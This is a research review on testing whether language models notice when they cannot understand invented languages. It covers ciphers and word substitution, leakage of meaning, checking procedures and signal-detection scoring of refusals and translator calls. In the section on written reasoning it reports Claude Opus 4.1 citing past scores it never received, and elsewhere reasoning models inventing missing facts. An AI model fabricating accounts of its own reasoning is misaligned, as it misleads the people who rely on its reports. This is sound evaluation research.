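A published set of 1,000 word problems of about 60 tokens each would total 60,000 tokens. In this experiment, that much text raised the score noticeably but was not enough for good translation. The comparison probably overstates the danger for a small test set in ordinary pretraining, where the set would be a tiny part of the training data and might appear without translations. However, the English originals of a disguised text are often public too, and a few leaked words could spoil a test that depends on the model understanding nothing.

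The remedy is to publish the program, keep the seed private, and draw a new seed for each test. This takes almost no work for word substitution, and a character cipher only needs its letters reshuffled. Khouja and colleagues can draw further respellings from their existing rules. Camlang is harder to replace because a program could generate new roots, but the grammar would stay the same. This is one reason Liu and colleagues have not released the full grammar book and dictionary.

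Other researchers can repeat an experiment without the original seed, because the exact words should not matter. Similar results from several seeds are evidence that the first result did not depend on a lucky set of nonsense words.

A new seed is equally important after a model has trained on an invented language. Besides the 4,000 maths problems, Jayarao and colleagues' training data included 2,000 translation exercises in Kivari and Toqal. Whenever the model used the translator on a problem, it also saw the original next to its English version. A third language from a new seed would have shown whether the trained model could handle unfamiliar invented words. The nine languages they tested outside the training data were all natural ones, such as Igbo and Maori. Even a third invented language would leave one doubt, because its words would have the same syllable pattern as Kivari and Toqal,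 and the model might have learned to send anything with that pattern to the translator.

### Choosing the details

Word substitution is the most practical method for a first test of comprehension monitoring because it takes few resources, makes new versions of the language easy to generate, and allows exact translation. A character cipher based on a language other than English makes a good second test because it has regular endings and a different word order. If a model behaves the same way on both, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one method.

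With either method, researchers have to decide what to disguise. Numbers are the most awkward choice, because leaving them in makes answers easy to check but lets the model guess at the calculation. The name of the language matters only if the prompt mentions it. Jayarao and colleagues' maths prompt says only that the problem may be in any language, but their translation prompt names the source language. They chose plausible names so that the model could not tell from the name alone that the language was invented.

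| Choice | For keeping the original or a familiar form | For changing or removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The text looks more like ordinary writing, and many languages that were first written down recently use the Latin alphabet. | A new script hides resemblances to known words and lets researchers measure the effect of script, but makes the text look stranger. |
| Function words, such as "the" and "near" | "The kir nuf jem 3 rasket near the tomwig" provides a useful comparison in which the model can understand part of the sentence. | The model cannot use familiar small words to work out which words are nouns or verbs. |
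| Word order | Looking up each word gives a perfect translation. | The text no longer follows English grammar, but the translator needs more than a dictionary. |
| Names | Real foreign texts often contain names that a reader recognises. | Names cannot reveal the topic or suggest a country. |
| Numbers | The same program can check answers in every language. | The model cannot combine visible numbers into a plausible answer. |
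| Language name | A translation prompt may need one, and a plausible name gives little away. | Without a name, the model has to judge the text itself. |

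## Checking that no meaning gets through

If researchers generate the words of an invented language from a fresh, private seed, they can be almost certain that a model has never seen them, but some meaning may still get through. With enough text, a model might even work out the code.

An unfamiliar vocabulary can quickly become readable, as in *The Gostak*, a 2001 text game written with English grammar but invented nouns, verbs and adjectives. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models without web access could not translate these words at first. After ten minutes of play, a model gave roughly correct definitions of several. It took "dape" to mean a valid command, probably because the game kept rejecting its mistakes with "That's not a dape I recognise". Feedback or earlier translations could teach a model in the same way during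 a comprehension test, so researchers should start a new conversation for each question.

### Numbers and notation

Some maths problems can be solved from the notation alone. For example, replacing the word in "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" with an invented one might give "Gorvip 3x + 5 = 20". A model can still understand enough to answer 5, so it would be wrong to decline the problem as unintelligible. Kivari and Toqal leave notation unchanged, so problems of this kind stay solvable in both.

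Word problems reveal less, but they still give the model some information. In the problem about Mara's apples, a model might guess that it should multiply 12 by 7 and then either add or subtract 9. Picking between the two at random, it would get the right answer half the time without understanding any of the words.

A model can also infer the subject of a text from its numbers. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a sports report on the day ESPN published it, so that no model could have trained on it. They replaced most of the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) with nonsense but kept the numerals. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrase "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", almost exactly the original. Those two numbers are typical of a season in American football, and once the model had identified the sport, it could also work out that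 the text mentioned a one-year deal for $12 million. It also named two real football teams, but they were the wrong ones.

### English with nonsense content words

The researchers call this kind of text "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky*. Their method keeps the word order, function words and endings such as -ing and -ed. A passage about American law included the words "sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out from the passage that federal law has supremacy over state law. It got only details wrong, such as changing medical device labels to cigarette labels.

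Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then replaced every content word in the same passage with BLANK, which hid which words were repeated. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the legal principle and even named Massachusetts, the state in the original. Grammar alone is very unlikely to have revealed the state, so the model probably drew on its memory of this passage or similar ones. The passage comes from the supplement to a published paper, and the researchers could not tell whether it was in the training data.

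These were selected examples. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested the method on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. They told GPT-5.1 that nonsense words had replaced English ones, and asked for a specific translation without placeholders such as "something". A separate program then scored how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, with 1 for identical texts. The average was .59, compared with .43 when the same translations were scored against randomly chosen passages of the same genre, so the model had recovered much more than the general style.

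Memory explains some of the best results. GPT-5.1 restored the opening of *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, scoring .99. But Lupyan and Yang also compared nine unpublished student essays with published texts on the same topics. The essays averaged .61 and the published texts .69, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. One essay scored .92, while a Wikipedia extract on the same topic scored .54.

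The researchers also degraded the 150 passages in other ways to find out which clues mattered.

| What Lupyan and Yang changed | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Content words replaced with BLANK | .592 |
| Content words replaced with nonsense | .589 |
| The same, with most punctuation removed | .560 |
| The same, with auxiliary verbs also replaced | .558 |
| The same, with auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | .499 |
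| Content words replaced, all text in lower case and numerals removed | .476 |

Small words help a lot, since replacing auxiliary verbs and prepositions removed more than half of the advantage over the .43 baseline. Capitals and numerals seem to matter at least as much, but Lupyan and Yang removed both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The similarity score is also imprecise. In its middle range, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few correct details.

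The findings cast direct doubt on any invented language that keeps real function words. Kivari and Toqal are safer because they replace these words too and do not keep the English endings. None of Lupyan and Yang's conditions removed that much English. The scores in the table fall towards the baseline as clues are removed, which is encouraging, but they do not show what the score would be for a text with no English words.

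How much meaning gets through also depends on the length of the text and the model. When Lupyan and Yang had passages translated one sentence at a time, the translations improved as the context grew, so a word problem of two or three lines should reveal less than a full page. Of the models they tried, Gemini 3 Pro did best, and those that didn't write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering did the task badly or not at all.

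People can also work out some meanings when words are replaced with nonsense. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a 600-word children's story once in Jabberwockified English. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". No one who had not read the story chose that answer.

### Word order and names

The English word order and repetition that remain in Kivari and Toqal are weaker clues. A model that had picked out the word for "the" in a long text could predict that a noun would probably follow soon, but that would not reveal what the sentence is about. The BLANK passages don't show how much word order reveals by itself, because their function words were still in English. A character cipher based on Turkish or Hindi does not entirely remove the word order clue, because the model may have learned the word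 order of those languages too.

A single name can reveal far more of the meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas disguised a new Reddit post in which someone asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is eaten raw in the Netherlands. From the disguised text, OpenAI's o3 model produced a post about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe in the United States. It got the outline of the story right, in which a shopper buys a food, tastes it at home, reads the label and starts to worry. When the researchers restored the one word "Netherlands", the model got everything important right except the kind of meat. It wrote about Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf and whether it was safe to eat without cooking.

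Researchers need to replace place names along with the other words, and to check for brands, currencies and dates. Testing a second version with the place names left in would show how much they help the model.

### Sounds and word length

An invented word can suggest its meaning by its sound, as "splash" does in English. Linguists call this iconicity, or sound symbolism. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could create and interpret such words. They told GPT-4 about a fictional South American tribe whose language used sound symbolism, and asked it to invent words for 68 meanings. For "movement" it suggested "Looana", with long vowels and soft consonants to suggest flowing. The researchers produced one list with Czech prompts and another with German ones.

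Next, 672 Czech and German speakers saw two meanings and the two matching invented words, and chose which word went with which meaning. Guessing would give 50%. The speakers were right in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the group and the list, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 75% and 82%. Czech speakers in an earlier study with the same method scored 57% on real Turkish words and 60% on real Japanese ones.

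GPT-4 generated these words to be guessable, so the result does not mean that randomly generated nonsense conveys meaning through sound. If a generator assigns syllables without regard to meaning, any match between sound and meaning is a coincidence. The risk comes from asking a language model to invent the vocabulary, because it may include clues that it or another model can use.

Word length needs more attention because, in all of the tests with models, the best predictor of success was whether the longer invented word went with the longer Czech or German one. Jayarao and colleagues matched their nonsense words to the English originals in length, which preserves this clue. It helps a model separate short function words from longer nouns and verbs, though not work out that "nuf" means "dog". Lupyan and Yang assigned their nonsense words regardless of length, which is better when the aim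 is to stop leaks.

### Could a model break the code?

A character cipher creates a further risk, because the text itself can contain enough information to reveal the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how much text this takes. His unicity distance is the length at which only one key is likely to turn the coded text into something sensible:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key, the number of bits needed to specify one key out of all possible keys. An alphabet of 26 letters has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸, as *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes. More exactly, H(K) is 88.4 bits.

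D is the redundancy of the language per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. English letters are so predictable from their neighbours that they carry only about 1.5 bits each, on a common estimate. The difference is 3.2 bits, so

U = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

The number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is roughly 2^(88.4 − 3.2n), where n is the number of letters in the text. With 20 letters, there are about 22 million such keys. With 40 letters, the chance that even one exists is about one in a trillion.

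Bafna and colleagues shuffle vowels and consonants separately, which leaves fewer possible keys. With 5 vowels and 21 consonants, the entropy drops to log₂(5! × 21!) = 72.4 bits, and the unicity distance to about 23 letters. Accented letters raise the figure somewhat. Hiding which of 100 languages is the source adds only log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, or about two more letters.

The English version of Mara's problem has 73 letters, so in principle a letter cipher would not protect it. But the formula assumes a solver that can check every possible key. In practice, the cipher protects the problem only as long as the model cannot or does not do the computation needed to find the key.

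A small program can already do that work. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter neural network to solve English letter ciphers with spaces and punctuation intact. On texts of under 30 characters, it often made five or more errors, as Shannon's theory suggests. At about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one error, and beyond about 150 characters, about 95% had no errors. Mara's problem is 98 characters long, including numerals, spaces and punctuation. Shen and Smith have published their code, so a model that can download and run programs might not need to solve the cipher itself.

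### Why whole words are harder to decode

The same formula gives a very different result for word substitution. Jayarao and colleagues' vocabulary has 962,531 words. If every way of matching these words to the nonsense words is equally likely, the dictionary has an entropy of log₂(962,531!), or about 17.7 million bits. A word chosen at random from this vocabulary would carry 19.9 bits, while a word in ordinary English text carries about 7 bits, assuming four or five letters at 1.5 bits each. The redundancy is therefore about 13 bits per word, which gives

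U ≈ 17,700,000 / 13 ≈ 1.4 million words.

This is the amount of text needed to recover the whole dictionary, but reading one problem takes only part of it. Common words would also become clear much sooner than rare ones, so a model might get the gist of a text long before it could recover every word. The figure is best taken as a sign of how much larger the task is.

A single short problem can contain too little information for any solver to recover its meaning after word substitution. Mara's problem has 12 different words, and 10 of them occur only once. If "Mara gives 9 apples away" becomes "Mara buys 9 apples today", the correct answer changes from 75 to 93, but after substitution both versions have the same pattern of new and repeated words. Apart from any clue in the word lengths, no solver could tell from this problem alone which version it had. With a character cipher, the letters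 within each word provide far more evidence.

This protection weakens if the model sees a lot of text in the same invented language, and translations weaken it much faster. Each time a translator returns the English version of a Kivari problem, the model can work out the meanings of another dozen or so words. If the language is a character cipher based on English, one translated sentence reveals much of the key. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, networks trained on prompts that alternated coded and ordinary letters learned to decode further text with keys they had not seen before. General-purpose models may be worse at this, but starting a new conversation for each problem prevents them from using earlier text and translations to decode later problems.

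### How well models solve ciphers

Bafna and colleagues tested whether their character ciphers hid the meaning of a text, rather than relying on the number of possible keys. They first gave GPT-5.1 almost no help and asked it to translate disguised text in ten languages into English. The output was largely unrelated to the source, and every language scored below 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

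They then directly asked GPT-5.1 to break the cipher. For each of 150 texts in disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, it had to guess the source language, work out the method, recover the original and translate it. It usually guessed English for every language except Polish. It often identified Polish correctly, perhaps because the cipher shuffles letters within the same alphabet and leaves distinctive ones such as ł and ń in the text. Even then, the text it gave as the original was close to random, again with BLEU scores below 5.

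The English translations produced without word lists or examples averaged 23 on chrF, which measures character overlap. Those produced by a plain request to translate had scored 26. Neither score is evidence of understanding, since unrelated English texts also share many short letter sequences. Researchers who use chrF therefore need to take the score of an irrelevant translation, rather than zero, as the baseline.

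The check covers only GPT-5.1. Bafna and colleagues also used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for translation, but did not ask them to decipher anything. The researchers acknowledge that a model might succeed with special training, more text or better instructions. Lupyan and Yang's success with the same model, GPT-5.1, is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though their task was easier because the source was clearly English and still had its function words. They also turned on a reasoning mode.

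Some codes don't hide a message's meaning from a model. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and is a familiar way to hide spoilers online. When Invent with Python (2026) sent Gemini 3 Pro a message in ROT13, the model named the code and replied correctly. Shifting the letters by another fixed number is little better, because there are only 25 possible shifts.

Results on harder ciphers are improving, though the tests are not directly comparable. On *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems that included ROT13 and simple rearrangements of letters, the best models scored only about 45 out of 100, and reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted results for five newer models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, which broke between 65% and 86% of a set of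 modern encryption schemes with known practical weaknesses. Models that can break these schemes may well be able to write a program that solves a letter cipher, although the two work very differently.

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. In the proposed solution, each number selects a word in the accompanying book, and the first letters of these words spell out a royalist prayer. This result is less useful here because it does not involve a letter cipher and readers have questioned it. Comments on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) link to a posted refutation and ask whether the puzzle appears in the original 1653 edition.

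Researchers can reasonably keep using character ciphers with small models that have no tools. For a strong reasoning model, GPT-5.1's failure is no longer enough reassurance, so word substitution is safer, especially if the model can run code.

### A checking procedure

Before they test whether a model notices that it doesn't understand, researchers should check how much it understands. For these checks, the prompt should require a best guess every time, because a refusal provides no evidence about comprehension. The same problems can go through six steps:

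1. **Measure native success.** Give the model the invented version without a translator, and give it the English version separately. The English result shows whether it could solve the problems if it understood them.
2. **Find the chance level.** With four answer options it is nominally 25%, but a model may do better by choosing the most plausible option. If the options are still in English, show them without the question and see how often the model is right.
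3. **Show only the numbers.** Delete the invented words and leave the numerals and symbols where they were, so that Mara's problem becomes "12. 7. 9. ?". If the model does just as well, there is no sign that the words helped.
4. **Shuffle the words.** Mix up the invented words within each problem but keep the numbers in place. If success drops, the original word order was probably giving something away.
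5. **Change the meaning.** Edit the English original so that the answer changes but the numbers stay the same, then disguise it again with the same dictionary. See whether the model's answer changes to match.
6. **Try to break the language.** Give the strongest available model several problems at once, explain how the language was made and ask for a translation. Any correct topic or plot is a warning, even if most of the words are wrong.

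Jayarao and colleagues found 6.0% native success on maths in Kivari and Toqal. This could come from lucky guesses, problems that can be solved from their notation alone, or some understanding of the words. The numbers-only version helps test the last possibility. If the model also solved about 6% from the numbers and symbols alone, it would seem unlikely that understanding the words explained its success.

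Such a comparison can miss a small effect if it uses too few problems. Suppose a model solves 18 of 300 problems in the invented language and 15 of 300 other problems of the same kind from the numbers alone. The difference is one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, so the words could still be helping with up to one problem in 20. Narrowing the margin to one point either way would take about 4,000 problems in each version.

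Some checks should produce no successes at all, such as translating the text correctly. Even then, the true success rate might not be zero. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

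With no successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. With none in 300, the upper limit is about 1%. A quick approximation of this limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

These limits apply only to the model, the prompt and the kind of text that the researchers checked. A language that passes the check with Qwen3-4B may still convey some meaning to a larger model that can reason at length, so each new model needs its own check.

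## Choosing the responses and scoring them

To test whether a model notices that it doesn't understand an invented language, researchers need to let it respond in a way that depends on noticing. They also need to rule out other causes of that response.

### Monitoring and control

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into two levels. The object level does a task, such as reading a question, and the meta level supervises it. Monitoring carries information about the task up to the meta level, and control carries adjustments back down. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) builds a test for language models on this framework and stresses that control does not always follow from monitoring. For example, a student may notice that a paragraph made no sense and read on anyway, or may reread every paragraph whether or not it made sense.

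For a language model, comprehension monitoring is the monitoring side of this framework, and the response policy is the control side.

### Four possible responses

The simplest option is to ask the model to rate how well it understood, for example from 0 to 100. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that ratings contain more information than a yes or no because each level can serve as a separate cut-off. However, a low rating may only reflect what people usually write about strange-looking text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their decisions to answer a question or hand it to a teammate. Stated confidence generally followed outward signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, more closely than the decisions did. It was also usually less closely related than the decisions to the models' own uncertainty,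 measured by the probabilities they gave the answer options.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found a similar limit in 21 open models by comparing each model's answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. After allowing for how similar the models were, they found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted another model's. A rating of 10 out of 100 is therefore not a direct measurement of anything inside the model.

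A refusal is stronger evidence than a rating because the model gives up its chance of a correct answer. But refusals depend heavily on instructions and training. Jayarao and colleagues' maths prompt requires a final answer in a box and offers no way to decline, so a model that honestly admitted it couldn't understand the problem would score nothing. Training that discourages unhelpful refusals could also make such admissions less likely. Conversely, a model may refuse an invented text because it looks like a harmful request in code. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the standing instructions given to 13 models before each request. Every model refused more readily under instructions that prioritised refusing than under ones that prioritised answering. The study tested harmful and harmless requests, but instructions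 could easily affect responses to unreadable ones in the same way.

If the model asks a question instead, the wording can show what it treats as missing. "Which language is this?" fits an invented text, whereas "Would you like a short answer or a full solution?" could follow a problem that the model understands. Some models may ask such questions by default, or because the prompt tells them to clarify anything ambiguous. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that standard evaluations often count clarifying questions as refusals. Researchers can score questions separately from refusals and reply with the English version to see whether the model can use the help it requested.

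Of the four responses, a call to a translation tool can be the most convincing evidence that a model doesn't understand the language, but only if calls carry a penalty. After Jayarao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a translator it could call without penalty, its rate of translator use on maths problems in high-resource languages rose from 0.7% to 87.7%, while its success rate stayed at 64.3%. A call from that model is hardly evidence that it didn't understand the problem. Their tool instructions also suggested translating the input into English to understand it, which could prompt calls by itself. In translation exercises, a model may call the tool because the tool translates better than it does.

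The penalty for using the tool has to affect the model to be useful. Researchers can subtract it from the reward during training or state it in the prompt as part of the scoring rules. A penalty that appears only in the researchers' own calculations gives the model no incentive to use the tool less.

### When help is worth the cost

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing. Let p₀ be the chance of success without help, p₁ the chance with help, and k the cost of the help in points. The model should seek help when

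p₁ − p₀ > k

Jayarao and colleagues' results give realistic values. The table compares a version of their model trained without a translator to one trained with a translator it could use without penalty. It sets the penalty for using the translator at a tenth of a point.

| Maths problems | Success without translator (p₀) | Success with translator (p₁) | Expected gain | Better choice if k = 0.10 |
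|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 0.663 | 0.643 | −0.020 | Answer directly |
| Kivari and Toqal | 0.070 | 0.560 | 0.490 | Call the translator |

In Kivari and Toqal, the translator would be worth up to 0.49 points. In the high-resource languages, it would be worth nothing, and the small loss from using it could easily be due to chance. The comparison is approximate because the two versions had different amounts of training and the one with the translator did not use it on every problem.

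A model facing a single problem doesn't have this table. It has to estimate the chance q that it has understood the text. Say it solves 65% of the problems it understands, 5% of those it doesn't, and 60% of any problems after translation. Its chance of success without help is then

p₀ = 0.65q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.60q

and it should call the translator when

q < (0.55 − k) / 0.60

When calling the translator deducts no points, the model should call it unless it is at least 92% sure that it has understood. The threshold drops to 75% when a call deducts 0.10 points and to 42% when it deducts 0.30. A larger deduction therefore justifies fewer calls even when the model's monitoring of its own understanding has not changed, so researchers should compare call rates only at the same deduction.

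Declining follows a similar rule. If a wrong answer loses w points and declining earns zero, answering is worthwhile when

p₀ > w / (1 + w)

A model guessing among four answer options has a 25% chance of being correct, so declining is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a third of a point. Ackerman tried a game in which a correct answer gained a point, a wrong answer lost a point and passing left the score unchanged, so a model should have passed whenever its chance of being correct was below 50%.

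### Telling a failure to notice from a decision to answer

To separate monitoring from policy, researchers can run the same problems twice, once demanding an answer and once allowing the model to decline. If the model declines the invented version only when allowed to, and still answers the English version, it probably had some awareness that it didn't understand the invented language but answered because an answer was demanded. The English version is essential because permission to decline may make a model decline more of everything.

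Researchers can also interrupt the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, on maths problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key fact. The prompt allowed "I don't know". In the main comparison, the weakest model correctly abstained 17% of the time and the strongest 54%. In some of the other responses, the model invented the missing fact, and in some it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

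The researchers then stopped the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The models could respond with "I don't know" in more than half of the circular cases and in a notable share of the cases with invented facts. They could often explain what was wrong with the problem too. This is good evidence that some models notice that a problem is unanswerable and keep reasoning anyway, but it probably overstates how many do. Each problem had several stopping points, which gave the models several chances to produce "I don't know", and asking them to explain why the problem was unanswerable revealed that it was.

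Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the models' reasoning, most of the classifiers could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same result with an invented language would show even less, because a classifier could succeed just by detecting unusual spelling.

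Written reasoning is easier to obtain. If a model writes "I can't read this, but 12 × 7 − 9 looks likely" and returns 75, it has probably noticed that it can't understand the question and answered anyway. If it writes only the calculation, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and not mentioned it. Models can also make up explanations. In Ackerman's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its decisions by citing its past scores, which it had never received. It put its accuracy at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

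The reason a model gives should at least match the actual problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of recommendations, records a "right-reason hit" when a model rejects a faulty recommendation and names the rule the recommendation breaks. In a similar check for invented texts, "I don't recognise this language" would pass, but "The diagram is missing" would not.

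### Why the test needs a known language

A model that declines all 100 problems in an invented language gets a perfect score, but it may decline English problems just as often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general tendency to respond one way.

A hit occurs when the model declines or seeks help on a text it doesn't understand. A false alarm is the same response to a text it does understand. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

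d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. The first formula gives d-prime, which measures how well the model discriminates between the two kinds of text and is zero when it declines both equally often. The response criterion c is negative for a model that tends to decline and positive for one that tends not to.

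Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of declined problems and 1 to the total. The table applies it to four imaginary models, each tested on 100 problems in an invented language and the same 100 in English.

| Model | Declined in invented language | Declined in English | d-prime | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
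| Always declines | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.58 |
| Never declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Balanced | 90 | 10 | 2.52 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 64 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.91 |

If the test used only the invented language, the model that always declines would score highest, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two languages at all. The balanced model would also score well above the reluctant one, even though they separate the languages equally well and differ only in how readily they decline. The test therefore needs matched problems in a known language. These reveal false claims of ignorance, much as pseudowords in a vocabulary test reveal when people claim to know words they don't.

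The known-language problems should have the same content, prompt, answer format and tools as the invented ones. The model should also be able to solve them, because it may decline a hard English problem that it understands. Adding a second known language, such as French, would reveal whether a model declines everything except English. The number of problems limits how precise the scores are. With 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the balanced model's d-prime runs from about 2.0 to 3.0.

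Matched pairs also allow a simpler score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models with tools 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained one task the model should carry out and a slightly altered version it should not. A model earned credit only if it handled both correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. A model that refused at random with probability r would get a pair right with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

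Models with similar overall accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose accuracy was 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. If the tool were a translator, we would need to encourage the first model to use it more often and the second to use it less.

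The wording of a yes/no question can also affect the criterion. Dong and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they tested for this seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased towards answering "No". Researchers should therefore ask the question both ways, such as "Do you need a translation?" and "Can you answer without a translation?".

Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment shows why the instructions must be identical for both languages. The average criterion was 0.30 under instructions to prioritise refusal and 0.55 under instructions to prioritise answering. Average d-prime varied less consistently, from 2.25 to 2.46 between the types of instruction that differed significantly. This suggests that a prompt that produces more admissions of incomprehension may only have made the model more willing to decline. The experiment used only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three most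 advanced models, so the result is more reliable for the ten open models.

Both formulas assume that the evidence for incomprehension varies equally for the two kinds of text. This assumption may be wrong, but confidence ratings can test it. The criterion depends on the mix of items, so researchers should not compare its value between tests with different items.

### Coding the responses

Researchers must sort free-text responses into types before they can count hits and false alarms. The codes below use the invented version of Mara's problem, in which "kerwom" stands for "apples".

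| Code | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Writes that it can't read the text, and gives no answer | Hit |
| Request | Asks for a translation or the name of the language, or calls the translator | Hit |
| Fabricated translation | Presents "Anna buys 12 loaves of bread" as the meaning of the first sentence | Miss |
| Reply as if in another language | Identifies the text as Hungarian, or answers in Hungarian | Miss |
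| Echo | Repeats the text with little or no change | Miss |
| Answer from cues | Calculates 12 × 7 − 9 and returns 75 | Miss |
| Attempted decipherment | Reasons that "kerwom" appears three times and probably means the things being counted | Depends on how the response ends |

If the model guesses the correct answer, 75, the response still counts as a miss, because the score depends on whether the model declined to answer or asked for help. When the problem is in English, saying that it doesn't understand or asking for help counts as a false alarm.

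Many responses need two codes, one for what the model wrote about its understanding and one for what it finally did. For example, "I can't read this, but the answer is probably 75" contains both an admission and an answer based on cues. Separate codes let researchers count how often the model apparently noticed that it couldn't read the text and answered anyway. The d-prime calculation should use only the final action. Attempted decipherment shows that the model treated the text as something it couldn't simply read, but the response counts as a hit only if the model then declines or asks for help.

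Published coding rules differ on hedged answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its automatic judge to count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. Under the stricter rule in Liu and colleagues' *AgentAbstain*, a model that carries out a critical action while expressing doubts has not abstained. The stricter rule suits a test with an invented language, because a hedged answer of 75 still gives the user a number.

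Automatic judges can mistake hedged responses for abstentions. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic detector labelled 43 of 100 responses as abstentions, compared with 33 by a majority vote of human annotators. Most of the extra labels arose because the detector gave too much weight to hedging, and some of those responses ended with a definite answer. Human coders should therefore check a sample of responses from each language.

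Coders should not know which language a response came from. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge saw only the model's output, which kept it from favouring the response that the prompt had asked for. This makes fabricated translations hard to identify, because an English paragraph about bread could be a real translation from French. Coders can label it "translation", and researchers can then compare it with the original. A program can find most echoes by measuring their overlap with the input. Jayarao and colleagues used such a filter when preparing their training data, rejecting any translation that scored above 0.9 against its source on a scale from 0 to 1.

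### Tests of metacognition with readable questions

Several recent experiments measure how models act on their own uncertainty, but they use questions the models can read. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and a record of which ones a fictional teammate got right. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, trying to maximize their combined number of correct answers. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should hand over those questions.

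Ackerman tested models released from early 2024 to August 2025 on scientific and factual questions, and compared their decisions about whether to answer with their earlier results when they had to answer everything. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having got it right earlier was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between the models' decisions and their uncertainty about the answer options reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough to beat both its own earlier score and the teammate's. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

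An earlier paper on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, separates self-knowledge from the general readiness to delegate. Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little, yet Grok 3 showed significant self-knowledge on all four question sets. A model that delegates too much or too little has a poor policy, like a badly placed criterion, but it can still monitor its own knowledge usefully.

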